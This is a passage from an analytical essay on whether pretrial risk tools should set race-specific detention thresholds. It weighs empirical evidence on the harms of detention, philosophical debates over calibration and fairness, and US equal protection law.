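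This result needs caution because the study's non-Black defendants include Hispanic and Asian people as well as white ones, and Koppel and colleagues offer no explanation for it beyond calling for more research. When someone had several cases with different outcomes, the researchers kept one in which a judge had detained the person. That rule affects frequently arrested people most and may have distorted the comparison. Still, Stevenson's finding about first arrests suggests why the pattern could be real. If the Black defendants in New York had longer records on average, they may have had a lower chance of acquittal or dismissal to begin with, so detention could reduce that chance by less.

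Other studies confirm the average effect but don't settle whether it differs by group. Koppel and colleagues report that an earlier New York study by Leslie and Pope found a 14-point effect on felony convictions. In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) explain why the pressure to plead guilty is so strong in minor cases. Prosecutors routinely offer detained people time served or probation, so pleading guilty gets them out of jail, and someone who could lose a job or an apartment may feel unable to refuse. The study found that detained people were about 25 percent more likely to plead guilty and 43 percent more likely to get a jail sentence than similar defendants who were released. This pressure by itself would make detention worse for people who have jobs than for people who don't.

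In Miami-Dade County, Florida, being assigned a harsher bail judge made Black and Hispanic defendants less likely to vote afterwards, and the racial disparity came only from inexperienced judges. The disparity may have arisen because harsh judges detained more minority defendants, rather than because detention harmed each of them more. The fact that it depends on the judge's experience points toward the first explanation.

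All of these estimates apply to defendants whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would detain. This limitation matters less because changing a threshold also mainly affects people in the middle. A more serious problem is that some of these defendants would have reoffended, while the argument for group weights concerns those who would not. Harmless defendants may have weaker cases against them and so more to lose. In Philadelphia, Stevenson found that detention did more damage where the evidence tended to be weak, as in assaults that depend on a witness's word. In such cases, detention added an expected 18 months in prison before parole eligibility, compared with almost no effect in cases such as drug possession, though the estimates are rough. Nobody has shown that the innocent or harmless members of one race lose more than those of another.

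Neither Stevenson nor Koppel and colleagues estimate effects by sex. In New York, women made up 23 percent of the people released at arraignment but only 9 percent of those detained, so it would have been hard to estimate effects for them separately.

### The sentence

If detention leads to a conviction that would not otherwise have happened, the whole sentence is part of the harm caused by the mistake, so average gaps in sentencing are relevant in this case. If the court would have convicted the person anyway, only the increase in the sentence counts.

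The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in federal courts between fiscal years 2017 and 2021. After adjusting for the offense, the guideline range, criminal history and other factors, the Commission found that Black men received sentences 13.4 percent longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2 percent longer. As of September 2026, the Commission listed nothing newer on the subject.

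Most of that comes from the choice between prison and probation. Black men were 23.4 percent less likely than white men to get probation alone, and Hispanic men 26.6 percent less likely. Among the 94 percent of people whom judges sent to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7 percent longer and Hispanic men's 1.9 percent longer. Black men's terms were 6.8 percent longer than white men's for sentences of up to 18 months, 1.3 percent longer for those between 18 and 60 months, and about 1 percent shorter for those above 60 months.

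Women of all races received sentences 29.2 percent shorter than men's, and the difference between Black and white women's sentences was not statistically significant. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8 percent longer than white women's overall, but 5.9 percent shorter among women sent to prison. Setting weights by average punishment would therefore give women's false positives less weight than men's, while the argument about mothers raising children alone supports giving them more.

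These gaps are small compared with the earlier examples, in which a false positive did 1.5 or 2 times as much harm in one group. If Koppel and colleagues' estimates for jail and prison sentences are right, and Black defendants' terms are longer by the federal 4.7 percent, a needless detention adds about 8 percent more time in custody for a Black defendant. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the calculation mixes city courts with federal ones and the margin of error in the New York figures is larger than the result.

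Adjusted gaps may also be too small. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had no data on the choices of police and prosecutors, and it treats criminal history as a legitimate reason for a longer sentence. If biased policing contributed to that history, the adjusted gap leaves out part of the extra time a defendant will face. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), a study of sentences from 2006 to 2020, puts the unadjusted gap between Black and white defendants at about 19 months, and attributes nearly 17 of those months to demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines. A significant difference for minority defendants remained in 14 federal districts after adjusting for such factors.

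There is a case for using the unadjusted gap to measure the harm of a false positive, because a wrongly flagged defendant faces the sentence that courts actually impose. But if the extra months result from a longer record or a particular kind of charge, then the record or charge is a better guide than race to who stands to lose more. Longer average sentences for Black defendants with a record are not evidence that a Black defendant without one stands to lose more.

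Decisions to imprison show a similar pattern in England and Wales. A Ministry of Justice analysis of 2015 convictions in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, put the odds of prison 53 percent higher for Black offenders than for white offenders in similar circumstances, and 55 percent higher for Asian offenders. Prison is a common outcome for these offenses, so the percentage differences in probability are smaller than the differences in odds. Like the American figures, these figures describe the level of punishment, not the effect of being wrongly flagged as high risk.

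The size of any extra penalty also depends on the courtroom. Bowman, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) found in *Race and Ethnicity in the Courtroom Workgroup* that racially diverse teams of court officials in Florida felony cases were generally less punitive, and that the patterns differed for Black and Hispanic defendants. A single statewide weight would average over such differences.

### Can a race-blind court pass on earlier bias?

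Defenders of group weights might reply that studies of a single stage miss how stages interact. Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, show how biased policing can worsen a person's plea bargain even if the prosecutor and the judge do not know the person's race.

The mechanism is bargaining, in which people accept worse terms when they expect less from refusing. Lu and Mungan cite research on German workers in which a shortage of alternative jobs accounted for a fifth of the pay gap between women and men. Their model has two periods. In each, the police charge a person with probability p, which is higher for the over-policed group, and the prosecutor then makes the harshest offer the person will accept. A trial would end in conviction with probability q, which is the same for everyone. A conviction brings a penalty z and a stigma s, such as employers' reluctance to hire. The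 stigma of a first conviction lasts into the second period, and a second conviction adds no further stigma.

A clean record is then worth less to someone who is likely to lose it soon anyway. Lu and Mungan show that entering the second period with a record costs an extra

(1 − pq) × s,

which gets smaller as p rises. A defendant with less to gain from an acquittal will accept a longer plea sentence. The offer in the first period is

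qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s.

Suppose z is 24 months, the stigma is as bad as 6 months in prison, and half of trials end in conviction. Let p be 0.2 for one group and 0.6 for the over-policed group. The later harm from a record is then as bad as 5.4 months in prison for the first group and 4.2 for the second, and their plea sentences are 6.3 and 6.9 months. The over-policed defendant serves about 18 days more, even though the prosecutor has treated both alike.

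The same equations imply that a wrong charge hurts the over-policed group less, even though its plea sentence is longer. Adding up the plea sentence, the immediate stigma and the later harm from the record gives 17.7 months for the first group and 17.1 for the over-policed one. The over-policed group's plea sentence is longer because its members have less to lose.

That result depends on Lu and Mungan's simplifying assumption that a record changes neither the chance of a new charge nor the penalty for it. Real courts punish repeat offenders more. Suppose that a person with a record who is convicted again serves an extra h months. The later cost of the record becomes

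s + pq × (h − s),

which rises with p whenever the repeat penalty is worse than the stigma. With h at 12 months, the record costs the first group 6.6 months and the over-policed group 7.8, and the total cost of a charge is now slightly higher for the over-policed group, at 18.9 months against 18.3. But the plea result has flipped as well. Over-policed defendants now have more to gain from an acquittal and hold out for a shorter sentence, 5.1 months against 5.7. So within this framework a group cannot both lose more from a record and accept worse pleas because it expects to be charged again. Someone who relies on Lu and Mungan's mechanism for plea bargains has to give up the claim about records, or find another reason for it.

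Lu and Mungan present their model as a theory, without data of their own. They do cite a study by Kutateladze and colleagues, in which prosecutors more often offered Black and Hispanic defendants pleas that included incarceration, even after accounting for the severity of the crime and criminal history. Other kinds of bias would produce the same pattern. Still, it is hard to dismiss their observation that the effect could persist for a time after the police stopped being unfair, because it requires only a belief that they will be unfair.

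Risk tools add to the repeat penalty because they count prior convictions. A conviction that followed from a needless detention raises the person's next score and makes another wrong flag more likely. This happens only if the police arrest that person again, so heavier policing makes the harm more frequent. Huq cites research on Minnesota in which criminal history scoring, though apparently neutral, had strongly unequal effects on nonwhite defendants. It is still uncertain how much one additional conviction raises later penalties, and whether it raises them more for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same earlier record.

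### Supervision

A person flagged as high risk may go home under supervision instead of to jail, and breaking the conditions can then lead to prison. Someone the court never placed under supervision cannot have it revoked, so here, unlike in the other links, any gap in revocations between groups is a gap in the harm that supervision adds.

The best evidence comes from North Carolina, where the economist Evan Rose studied a 2011 reform that curbed prison terms for breaking technical rules of probation, such as the requirement to pay fees. Before the reform, Black probationers went to prison at a rate about a third higher than white probationers. The reform closed that gap but barely changed the gap in reoffending. Rose concluded that people who broke the rules were riskier overall, but that the rules disproportionately affected low-risk Black probationers.

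This evidence is close to what is needed to support group weights, because it measures how the system treated people who posed little risk as a result of their being under supervision. However, courts had put the people in the study on probation because they had been convicted, not because they were wrongly flagged. The reform also shows that a state can remove the extra penalty at its source, leaving nothing for a higher threshold to offset.

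### Work

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) links court records to tax records and uses the assignment of bail judges to estimate how detention affects defendants' later lives. Detention increased convictions, mainly through guilty pleas, and reduced formal employment and the receipt of benefits tied to work and taxes. The main estimates pool defendants of all races.

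The most useful evidence on race is a hiring experiment that Devah Pager ran in Milwaukee and published in 2003. Pairs of young men of the same race applied for the same entry-level jobs with equivalent qualifications, and one man in each pair reported a drug conviction. Employers called back 34 percent of white applicants without a record and 17 percent of those with one. For Black applicants the figures were 14 and 5 percent, so white applicants with a record were called back more often than Black applicants without one.

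Which group lost more depends on how the loss is measured. The criminal record reduced callbacks by 17 per 100 applications for white applicants and by 9 for Black applicants, but it cut the white callback rate by half and the Black rate by almost two-thirds. If the harm is the time spent looking for work, the record added an average of about three applications per callback for a white man (from three to six) and thirteen for a Black man (from seven to twenty).

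The last measure seems closest to the harm a jobseeker suffers, and it supports the argument for group weights. It is also the most sensitive to small numbers, since the experiment covered only about 350 employers and very few Black applicants with a record got a call. Anyone using the result should decide which of the three measures counts as harm before looking at which group each one favors.

In a later and much larger experiment, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers who asked were 63 percent more likely to call applicants without a record. After the affected companies removed the question, white applicants' advantage over similar Black applicants grew from 7 percent to 43 percent. Employers who could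 not see whether applicants had a record seem to have assumed that Black applicants did. Where that happens, a Black jobseeker gets little benefit from a clean record, and so loses less by acquiring a conviction. This is the same logic and the same injustice as in Lu and Mungan's model, and neither implies that a false positive does more harm to a Black person.

### Family

Huq cites work by Sara Wakefield and Christopher Wildeman on the children of prisoners to support the view that the wider damage of imprisonment falls harder on minority families. Part of this difference again arises because more Black parents go to prison, so more Black children have a parent there. The case for a higher weight requires that each needless detention hurt a Black family more than it would hurt another family.

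Researchers who use judge assignment to measure how a parent's imprisonment affects children have found effects in opposite directions. In Sweden, Will Dobbie and colleagues found more teenage crime and lower employment among the children of parents whom a strict judge had sent to prison. The harm was concentrated in the most disadvantaged families, where teenage crime rose by 18 percentage points, and there was no detectable effect in better-off families. In Ohio, Samuel Norris and colleagues found that imprisoning a parent made children about 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison themselves. Prison may remove a dangerous parent from some homes and a good one from others. A wrongly flagged parent is more likely to be a good one, so the Ohio result probably understates the harm that false positives do to children.

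The Swedish result is the clearest sign that the same penalty can harm some families more than others. But it concerns disadvantage, and Swedish prison sentences are quite different from American pretrial detention.

### Which links are supported?

The table shows what the evidence does and does not establish about Black defendants in the United States, the group most often cited in this argument.

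| Link | Does a wrong flag or detention do harm? | Is the added harm larger for Black defendants? |
|---|---|---|
| Plea and conviction | Well supported | No difference found in Philadelphia; smaller in New York |
| Being sentenced to jail or prison | Well supported | About the same in New York |
| Length of sentence | Supported in Philadelphia | Average federal gaps are small after adjustment; added harm unmeasured |
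| Record and next score | Follows from how the tools work | Assumed |
| Revoked supervision | Supported | Yes, in one state, among low-risk probationers |
| Lost work | Well supported | Depends on how harm is measured |
| Effects on children | Disputed | Assumed; larger for disadvantaged families in Sweden |

For Hispanic defendants and for women the evidence is thinner still, and consists mostly of average sentences.

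The harm from detention also varies more with arrest history, and probably with the strength of the evidence, than with race. Detention raised convictions more than twice as much among people on their first or second arrest as among defendants generally, and its effect was probably much larger where the evidence was weak. So far, a public body that wanted to give extra weight to the most harmful false positives would have better grounds for weighting by these two factors than by race. The exception is supervision, where the rules themselves seem to have caught low-risk Black probationers more often than low-risk white ones.

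## Is it fair to hold people of equal risk to different thresholds?

Even if a wrong flag harms one group more, as seems to have happened to low-risk Black probationers under North Carolina's probation rules, a higher threshold for that group means that a court will detain one person and release another with the same risk. Some objections to this apply to any group-specific threshold, some only to thresholds based on race, and some to any detention based on a prediction.

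### One standard for everyone

Suppose again that a court uses a threshold of 0.25 for most people, but 0.33 for Black defendants because it believes that a wrong flag does them 1.5 times as much harm. If a white defendant and a Black defendant each have a 30 percent risk, the court detains the white defendant and releases the Black defendant, and the only difference it can point to between them is race.

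Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) supports the white defendant's complaint. Treating like cases alike requires deciding which similarity matters, and Mayson thinks that for a risk assessment it can only be similarity of risk. A tool fails at its only task if it calls one person high risk and another low risk when both have a 20 percent chance of rearrest. Mayson therefore regards a uniform threshold as part of what risk assessment means.

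But labeling people is different from detaining them, and whether a court should detain someone depends on both their risk and what detention would do to them. Mayson's argument does require that "high risk" mean the same thing for everyone. A court with group-specific thresholds should therefore report the same risk for two defendants of equal risk and give the difference in harm as its reason for treating them differently. Mayson's main target is error-rate parity, which asks for equal treatment of people who will turn out the same way. Nobody knows how people will turn out when the court has to decide, but the court can estimate later penalties in advance.

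The court can also reply that it applied one standard to both defendants, detaining people when releasing them has the higher expected harm. If the harm of a false negative is 3, the expected harm of releasing either defendant is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The expected harm of detention is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the white defendant and 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 for the Black defendant, so the same rule favors detaining the white defendant and releasing the Black defendant. This reply fits a theory of fairness in Babic and Johnson King's *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (2025), in which fairness depends on how much the decision-maker cares about people from different groups, not on the outcomes for those groups. A court that knew detention would hurt the Black defendant more, and ignored it, would arguably be showing unequal concern.

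A real difference between two people is not always a good reason to treat them differently. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness gives the example of airport screening. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden, and extra searches of the more likely ones can seem unfair.

People who want a uniform threshold often appeal to calibration, whose best-known philosophical defense is Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people who are each given a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people hold 75 percent coins and 8 hold 12.5 percent coins. In room B, 10 people hold 60 percent coins and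 10 hold 40 percent coins. Ten people in each room will get heads. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people who get tails in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 1 of the 10 people who get heads in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B.

The predictor is not unfair to people because of their room, so equal error rates cannot be necessary for fairness, even when base rates are equal. Of the eleven statistical measures Hedden considers, the example rules out all but calibration within each group as requirements of fairness. Hedden also defends calibration by arguing that a score with different meanings for two groups seems to treat people differently because of their group. The encyclopedia entry reports two replies. Lily Hu points out that a score calibrated by race will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people, unless it is perfectly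 accurate. Others doubt that an example about randomly assigned rooms shows much about race, which has a history. Hedden grants that race shapes people's lives in ways a room does not, but holds that one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is unnecessary.

Hedden's defense covers scores, and setting different thresholds by race doesn't change the scores' calibration. Hedden lists different bail thresholds for different groups among the steps a society might take against injustice outside the algorithm. But the flag loses calibration. In the earlier example, the two groups have identical risks, each with 400 people at 20 percent, 300 at 40 percent and 300 at 60 percent. If the threshold is 0.33 for one group and 0.50 for the other, 50 percent of the flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in the second.

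Lippert-Rasmussen uses a hiring example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* to examine whether that matters. An employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so a much smaller share of them is qualified. The hiring committee judges applicants of both sexes correctly 90 percent of the time.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
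| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 84% | 27% |

Researchers test employers for bias by sending them identical applications under men's and women's names, and this committee would pass. Yet its verdict of "qualified" is far less reliable for women than for men. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no unfairness to the men in this, and thinks most people would agree. That makes three plausible claims impossible to hold together:

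1. In hiring, a lack of calibration is not unfair bias.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. In sentencing, a lack of calibration is unfair bias.

Lippert-Rasmussen defends claim 1 by imagining that the employer gives every man five extra points. The verdicts on men could still be more reliable than those on women, so anyone who rejects claim 1 would have to accept that the men could complain of bias in a process rigged in their favor. On claim 2, Lippert-Rasmussen puts the burden of proof on those who see a difference and finds the obvious arguments for one weak. Using a computer to score defendants cannot matter, because a computer and a committee that reached the same verdicts would be equally fair. The state's role in punishing cannot matter either, because a state employer could hire in the same way. Lippert-Rasmussen replaces claim 3 with a weaker claim, that a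 lack of calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects a difference in base rates. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) adds in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that perhaps neither calibration nor error-rate parity is the right test of fairness.

The hiring case gives only limited support to group-specific thresholds. It removes the argument that the threshold must be uniform so that a flag means the same thing in every group. But the hiring committee would reach the same decision on an application whatever name was on it, while the court would detain one defendant and release another when their files differ only in race. Even the weaker version of claim 3 does not justify the court's decisions, because in the example of two groups with identical risks, the base rates are the same and the flags lose calibration because of a difference in harm.

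Loi and Heitz (2022) offer a closer parallel in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats someone worse because of their social group, and acts of that kind leave the group worse off. In their example, a judge has calibrated scores but uses different thresholds for men and women to equalize error rates. Each person wrongly refused parole suffers one unit of harm, and nobody else suffers any. Harmless men and women then suffer the same harm on average, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate.

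The same test applies when a false positive harms one group twice as much as the other. In the two groups with identical risks, harmless people bear an average of 0.48 units of harm in one group and 0.97 in the other under a uniform threshold of 0.33. Raising the second group's threshold to 0.50 cuts its average to 0.39. The gap is much smaller, but the first group now bears slightly more harm than the second. A different spread of risks would give a different result, because thresholds based on the harm of errors are not designed to equalize harm between groups.

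Loi and Heitz also give an example of miscalibration that wrongs people. If a film service accurately estimates how likely women are to enjoy a film, but gives men inaccurate estimates, the men will choose worse films. This is another reason for a court to adjust a threshold rather than the score.

The court can answer the white defendant, but its answer depends entirely on the figure of 1.5. If a wrong flag does not harm Black defendants more, the court has detained one person and released another solely because of race. Stevenson found no racial difference in the effect of detention in Philadelphia, and in New York detention added fewer convictions for Black defendants than for others. On that evidence, a bail court could not honestly give this answer today.

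### Race as a stand-in for harm

Even a correct group average can be wrong about most people in the group. Using race to estimate how much harm a wrong flag will do is statistical discrimination, which means using an easily observed trait to estimate one that is harder to observe. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, notes that this need not involve prejudice, false beliefs or miscalculation, and that an employer may find it reasonable. It can still be a poor method when better information is available.

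Suppose that 100 defendants in group A and 100 outside it all have a 30 percent risk, and that a false negative has a weight of 3. A false positive has a weight of 1 for most people, but 2 for anyone whom the courts would later punish with unusual severity. That group includes 40 of the defendants in group A and 10 of the others, so the average weight of a false positive is 1.4 in group A and 1.1 outside it. The table compares three rules.

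| Threshold | Group A | Others | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone (0.29) | Detain 100 | Detain 100 | 175 |
| By group (0.32 for A, 0.27 for others) | Release 100 | Detain 100 | 167 |
| By each person's own harm (0.25 or 0.40) | Detain 60, release 40 | Detain 90, release 10 | 150 |

Group-specific thresholds achieve about a third of the possible saving. They also release 60 members of group A who face only the ordinary penalty, and detain 10 people outside the group who face double that penalty. Those 10 have a much stronger complaint than the white defendant in the earlier example, because the court's own reasoning favors their release.

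Anyone who accepts the argument from unequal harm should therefore prefer to weigh each person's own expected harm. This would require estimating, alongside the risk score, how much worse the person's later penalties would be after a needless detention than after release. That estimate would be harder to make than a risk score, and harder to check. An agency can check a risk score by seeing which released defendants reoffend, but it can never observe what would have happened to the same defendant under the other decision. The most promising inputs are probably arrest history and the strength of the evidence, which both seem to change the effect of detention a good deal.

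Even an "individual" risk estimate relies on group statistics, because people on their first arrest are also a group. Philosophers disagree about when it is fair to judge individuals by such statistics. According to the encyclopedia entry, some think fairness rules out inferences from membership in certain groups, while others want decision-makers to use increasingly fine-grained statistics. Still others allow the use of race or sex if the decision-maker also considers the choices that set a person apart from the group. Using finer groups means fewer people are misjudged, but some always will be.

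A court would also have to decide which harms count. If it counts every harm, it will be slowest to detain people with good jobs and houses to lose, who are mostly not the people the argument is meant to protect. It could instead count only what the justice system imposes later, such as convictions, months in prison and revoked release. That would exclude the surgeon's career, but also the cleaner's lost job. The narrower list seems easier to defend in a court, because the court shares responsibility for later penalties in a way that it does not for the labor market.

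Race might still come back into the estimate, because if judges sentence Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same charge and record, an accurate forecast of harm has to include race. Hedden considers a similar problem, in which everyone in room A has an unlabeled coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and everyone in room B has one with a 30 percent chance. A predictor that ignores the rooms cannot be calibrated for both. Hedden would rather use the room than give up calibration, but thinks the conflict is usually a reason to get better information.

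In bail decisions, race may have little left to explain. The rough comparison of New York and federal figures suggested that a needless detention adds about 8 percent more time in custody for a Black defendant. That alone would raise a threshold of 0.25 to about 0.26. The objection that race is a crude stand-in therefore holds against race-based weights wherever a court can learn more about the person, and race plays at most a minor part in the estimate.

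### Repairing the later penalty instead

If courts later punish one group too harshly, the obvious remedy is to end the excess punishment, which is roughly what North Carolina's probation reform did. Changing the threshold helps fewer people. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.33 for Black defendants helps only those whose risk lies between the two figures. Everyone above 0.33 is still detained and still faces the extra penalty.

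Hedden makes the general case with an analogy to congestion pricing. A city that charges drivers to enter the center at rush hour will reduce traffic but burden the poor. It could exempt poor drivers, but Hedden thinks it should charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners, so that a separate policy addresses each problem. If the tax cut is politically impossible, the exemption may be the second-best policy, but Hedden denies that fairness requires it. By the same reasoning, a group-specific threshold would be a fallback for a court that cannot change the sentencing laws. Hedden also suspects that such thresholds may be too controversial to enact, in which case they would be politically impossible too.

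A bail judge can consider the harsh sentence a defendant may face without trying to correct the sentencing court, just as a judge who hesitates to detain someone because the local jail is dangerous is not trying to run the jail. In both cases the judge is asking what detention will lead to. But this reasoning applies to deserved sentences too, so the judge must also be slower to detain a repeat offender who justly faces a long term. To consider only unjust sentences, the judge would have to decide which ones are unjust in cases that nobody has argued yet. A legislature is better placed to settle that in advance.

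In practice, the danger is that bail and sentencing courts both correct for the same disparity. Suppose a wrong flag is as bad as 10 months in prison for most people and 15 for Black defendants, and a false negative is as bad as 30 months. The detention thresholds are then 10/40 = 0.25 and 15/45 = 0.33. If sentencing courts remove the extra five months, a wrong flag is as bad as 10 months for everyone and the threshold should be 0.25 for all. A bail court that keeps the old thresholds will still release Black defendants at 30 percent risk and detain white defendants at the same risk, although both now stand to lose the same amount. The expected harm of each such release is 0.3 × 30 = 9 months, against 0.7 × 10 = 7 for detention. White defendants could then fairly object to the different thresholds.

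If the sentencing reform removed only three of the five months, the right threshold for Black defendants would be 12/42, or 0.29. So the bail court needs to know how well the reform is working, which is often uncertain. Lippert-Rasmussen argues more generally that if we are unsure whether bias has been remedied at its source, we are also unsure how large a later correction should be.

This objection allows group-specific thresholds, but only as a second choice to reforming the penalty. The extra weight on false positives is justified only while the extra penalty lasts, and it should shrink as the penalty does.

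### Affirmative action in punishment

Opponents might call this affirmative action for defendants, a phrase that at least one advocate of a related policy uses with approval. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, proposes that sentencing tools treat race as a "plus factor", as universities did in admissions. A tool such as COMPAS would count being Black toward a lower risk score and discount factors that correlate with race but not with the defendant's own criminal activity. Its designers could weaken the plus factor if racial bias in the system declined. By Humerick's count, equal error rates in Broward County would have spared up to 10 percent of the Black defendants an unjustified high-risk label.

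Weighting false positives by harm differs from affirmative action in university admissions because it leaves the risk score accurate and bases the size of the adjustment on measured penalties rather than a general aim of making up for past wrongs. University places are also scarce, so admitting one applicant means rejecting another, whereas a court can raise the threshold for Black defendants without detaining any more white defendants. More white defendants would be detained, however, if officials lowered everyone else's threshold to keep the jail population constant.

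Mayson worries that "algorithmic affirmative action" could increase the burden on the people it is meant to help. If a tool misses half of all rearrests in each racial group, it misses twice as many in a group with twice as many rearrests, and the victims will often belong to the same community. Mayson also cites an experiment by Richard Berk with juvenile records to show that such adjustments can widen racial gaps. Berk's original algorithm forecast rearrest for 17 percent of white and 33 percent of Black juveniles. After Berk adjusted it to give both groups the same ratio of false positives to false negatives, the figures were 10 and 29 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 19.

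These are good arguments against matching error rates for its own sake. They are weaker against weighting by harm, which includes the harm from each missed offense in the same formula. The community can still be worse off if the weights are wrong.

The stigma objection is harder to answer, and the two groups with identical risks show how stigma could arise. With thresholds of 0.33 for the first group and 0.50 for the protected group, the people flagged by the court reoffend at rates of 50 percent and 60 percent, respectively. Among those not flagged, the rates are 20 percent and 29 percent. The protected group therefore appears more dangerous under either decision, although the two groups are equally risky. An employer who knew of the policy would have some reason to find a Black applicant's release less reassuring than a white applicant's.

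But the policy also keeps more members of the group out of jail, and jail stigmatizes them too. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Mayson's warning that race-specific sorting could breed "deep resentment" is also a conjecture, though a plausible one. The question would matter a great deal under the argument in *Affirmative Algorithms* (Zhang 2022) that equal accuracy cannot ensure equal justice in pretrial scoring. The paper appeals instead to relational equality, the idea that people should stand as equals in their dealings with one another. On that view, a policy could reduce time in custody and still fail Black defendants if it marked them as people whom the courts excuse. A uniform threshold could also fail them if it sent large numbers of them to jail.

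A policy's resemblance to affirmative action doesn't show that it is unjust. But the risk of stigma is a real drawback, and it arises mainly because the weight depends on race. Weights based on arrest history or the strength of the evidence would avoid most of it.

### Answering risk with help

Some critics think the problem lies in prediction itself, before anyone sets a threshold. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. Any forecast depends on the future resembling the past, so where police have arrested Black people more often, an accurate forecast of arrest will flag them more often. In her view, adjusting the algorithm distorts the reflection, and returning to judges' intuition replaces a clear mirror with a cloudy one, because judges rely on much the same facts and add their own biases.

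Mayson argues that if the available data don't fairly represent serious crime, courts should not predict it, and should not predict "any arrest" instead just because that is easier to measure. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission decided that it could not forecast violence accurately enough to give judges the scores, a decision Mayson approves of. Where prediction works, Mayson thinks the default response to high risk should be support, such as help with housing, training, drug treatment or a suspended driver's license.

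One of Mayson's examples is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a federal reentry court in Philadelphia that admits only people leaving prison whose risk of violent reoffending is medium to high. At each session, participants tell the judge how their lives are going, and the judge asks how the court can help. Mayson also warns that the support tends to disappear in practice in focused deterrence, a policing strategy in which officers are supposed to offer likely offenders social support and also threaten them with punishment.

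Offering support would change the calculation. If an unneeded offer of counseling does a thirtieth as much harm as failing to offer it to someone who goes on to offend, the threshold for offering it is 1/31, or about 0.03. A false positive would no longer lead to extra convictions or longer sentences, so that reason for giving one group a higher threshold would no longer apply. A group that gained more from help should have a lower threshold. But Mayson admits that researchers know very little about which measures reduce serious crime by particular individuals, though this is as true of electronic monitoring as of support.

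Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, judges reforms by whether they reduce society's reliance on prison. By that standard, risk scores do harm by making detention look scientific. Green notes that the top category in some tools corresponds to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8 percent. A court that detained people at that level would be treating a false negative as about 25 times as bad as a false positive. Officials can also move a threshold after adopting it. After several people released on gun charges in New Jersey were arrested again, and the attorney general's office applied pressure, the state changed its tool to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their score.

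Green also interprets the conflict between calibration and error-rate parity as one between formal and substantive equality. Calibration reflects formal equality, in which people with the same risk get the same score. Error-rate parity reflects substantive equality, in which groups bear similar burdens even if their circumstances differ. Green argues that a court in an unequal society cannot achieve both kinds of equality. A tool that predicted every crime perfectly would satisfy both measures but still send more Black people to jail, because past oppression has raised their risk. Green proposes less pretrial detention, fewer mandatory minimum sentences, support in place of punishment, and policies that lower the risk itself.

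Part of this critique supports weighting by harm. Green objects that tools that predict only crime make release look bad by definition, because a person in jail cannot offend outside it and the tools leave out the harm that detention does. A threshold that includes that harm partly answers this objection. The New Jersey episode weighs against such a threshold, because a state that can raise one group's threshold can later lower it.

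Neither critic's position removes the need to choose a threshold. Mayson would still allow detention of people who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person or group, and Green does not expect prisons to close soon. A judge who detains such people without a score applies a threshold without stating it. If states followed Mayson and Green, courts would detain far fewer people, and false positives would harm far fewer. For the people they still considered detaining, courts would have to decide whether a false positive harms some more than others.

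## Does the law allow thresholds that differ by group?

In the United States, a court or prison system that gave Black defendants a higher threshold would almost certainly lose a constitutional challenge, even if its figures on later penalties were right. Canadian law is more receptive, at least for Indigenous people. In Britain, Parliament passed an act in 2025 to stop a measure much milder than a racial threshold. The European Union regulates risk tools closely but has no rule on where officials set the threshold.

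### How American courts review racial lines

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding form of review, whenever a public body classifies people by race, even if its motive is good. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Richmond, Virginia, that made city contractors subcontract 30 percent of a contract's value to minority-owned businesses. As Hellman explains, courts also apply strict scrutiny when officials deliberately use a neutral-looking trait as a stand-in for race.

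To survive strict scrutiny, a government must show that it has a compelling interest and that using race is necessary to achieve it. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), which ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Supreme Court's earlier cases outside university admissions had recognized only two such interests. One was remedying specific, identified discrimination that had broken the law, and the other was preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The prison exception concerns emergencies, so it would not justify using race to decide whom to release before trial.

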